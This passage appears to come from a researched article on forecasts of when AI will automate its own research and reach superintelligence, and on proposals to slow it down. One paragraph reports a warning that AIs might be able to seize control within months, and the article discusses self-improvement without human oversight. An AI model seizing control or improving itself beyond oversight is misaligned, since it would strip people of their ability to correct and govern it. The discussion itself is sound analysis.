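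| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| May 2026 | Clark | An AI fully trains its successor | By the end of 2028 (over 60 per cent) |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Before 2028 (35 to 65 per cent) |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | In 2027 (somewhat under 50 per cent) |
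| November 2026 | Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

The survey, for which AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, gives by far the latest date. This is partly because machines would have to outdo people at every task, including physical ones, which is much harder than the other milestones. A superhuman AI researcher might arrive long before that. The answers are also three years old. The expected date had moved thirteen years earlier since a similar survey in 2022, so researchers today would very probably give an earlier date again.

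### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The AI Futures Project became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research later that year, and becomes superintelligent by year's end. *AI 2027* presented this as one plausible course of events, and Kokotajlo's own median at the time was a year later than the scenario.

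Their forecasts then moved back and forth. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The August revision changed little.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's assessment of Anthropic implied AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's August model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 per cent. All of the group's forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

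They checked this in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research ability along a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how many tasks it had automated gave late 2027. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from one company. METR's estimate was also the biggest single influence on the new dates, so if the true acceleration is closer to the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, much of the reason for the change disappears. Lifland and colleagues also admitted that they could not confidently explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

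According to Mowshowitz, the prominent AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that on the current course AIs might be able to seize control within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting, and he criticized any plan that would fail if the crucial events came later than 2027.

### Reasons to expect it later

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who researches intelligence explosions, considered two conclusions that people had drawn from METR's work. He agreed that AI would probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence.

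One reason for doubt was that waiting for experiments might limit how fast research could go. Davidson thought the recent doubling ruled out the strongest version of this objection, since research had already sped up without hitting such a limit. But the limit might still appear later, which he had always considered the most plausible version of the objection.

Progress could also slow if some improvements to algorithms only help in very large training runs, because AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not discover or use them. Davidson (2026) concluded in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this does count against an explosion. He guessed that the effect was small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

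Favaro and Clark discussed a slower future in which more computing power and data do not give AI systems the judgement of a great researcher. Progress might then stall until someone invented a successor to the transformer, the design behind current language models. They thought this unlikely, because every ability Anthropic could measure had kept improving. They also argued that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart.

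This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects research to stop without constant brilliance. It gives less support to the claim that AI could continue on its own, since a process that needs a major idea every few years would still need somebody to have it. Yudkowsky's plan for Elisson also depended on somebody having such ideas.

Some readers also distrusted the source. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's June article along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". A company that sells AI has a motive to exaggerate how useful it is. In August, however, Anthropic described its acceleration more cautiously in public than in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were simply trying to sell its products.

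### Scoring the recent forecasters

Early forecasts of seed AI expected too much, while recent ones have mostly expected too little. The writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts with events in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

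Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but even he expected the best model to solve only 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September, one had solved 94 per cent.

These are forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores, which anyone can check within a year or two. Their errors show that many forecasters underestimated the pace of progress on measurable tasks. The errors are weaker evidence about full self-improvement, which also depends on the abilities that benchmarks measure worst, so they don't by themselves justify moving every date for a self-improving AI earlier.

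### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it is similar to Yudkowsky's CRNS dates. If such a slowdown happens, the date could be wrong even if the group judged the technology correctly.

Some people in the AI industry support slowing down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

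In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would require the leading developers to assess the risks of their models, accept outside tests and admit evaluators to their offices. The laws would also let the government block dangerous training runs. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei did not want a general pause.

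The waiting period bears most directly on self-improvement. Suppose each generation of models takes six months and nothing useful happens during a three-month wait. A generation then takes nine months, and progress falls to two-thirds of its former pace. If AI researchers had cut the time for a generation to one month, the same wait would lengthen it to four months and slow progress to a quarter of its former pace. The rule would have little effect at first and much more as the loop sped up, because it would, in Ord's terms, put a minimum on the generation time.

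In practice the effect would be smaller. Staff could keep working with the older model during the wait, and a company could avoid the rule by improving its model in many small steps, none of which counted as producing a much stronger model.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to hold back competitors. Amodei's company could afford the new duties more easily than a small rival could. But the waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model, so it is a poor way to protect a leader. Lifland and colleagues preferred to go further than Amodei, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

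Kaplan's disclosure about training compute suggests that a limit on computing power alone would not hold back progress for long, because better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, perplexity (or pretraining loss), which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Companies would agree on a series of limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

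Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's figures. He wrote that uncertainty about how to make AI safe meant "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He also pointed out that the measure, pretraining loss, does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they help with AI research.

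A pause would also need several leading developers in more than one country to stop together and check that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but thought a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front. Yudkowsky had used much the same reasoning against slowing down before he changed his mind in 2002.

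### Chips and war

Governments can also slow AI by accident, or slow only some of the companies building it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stopped shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in late November 2026. The United States had tightened its rules to keep Chinese companies from using chips in foreign data centres. The halt will probably delay Chinese developers more than American ones, which may even find chips easier to buy.

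A war over Taiwan would affect every AI developer, because the island's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and no other company could replace its output quickly. Developers could keep improving their software on the chips they already owned, and automated research might even become more valuable to them. But Kaplan described computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and it is unclear whether AI could keep accelerating if a war cut off the supply of new chips for several years. A war that also destroyed data centres or power stations could stop the largest training runs.
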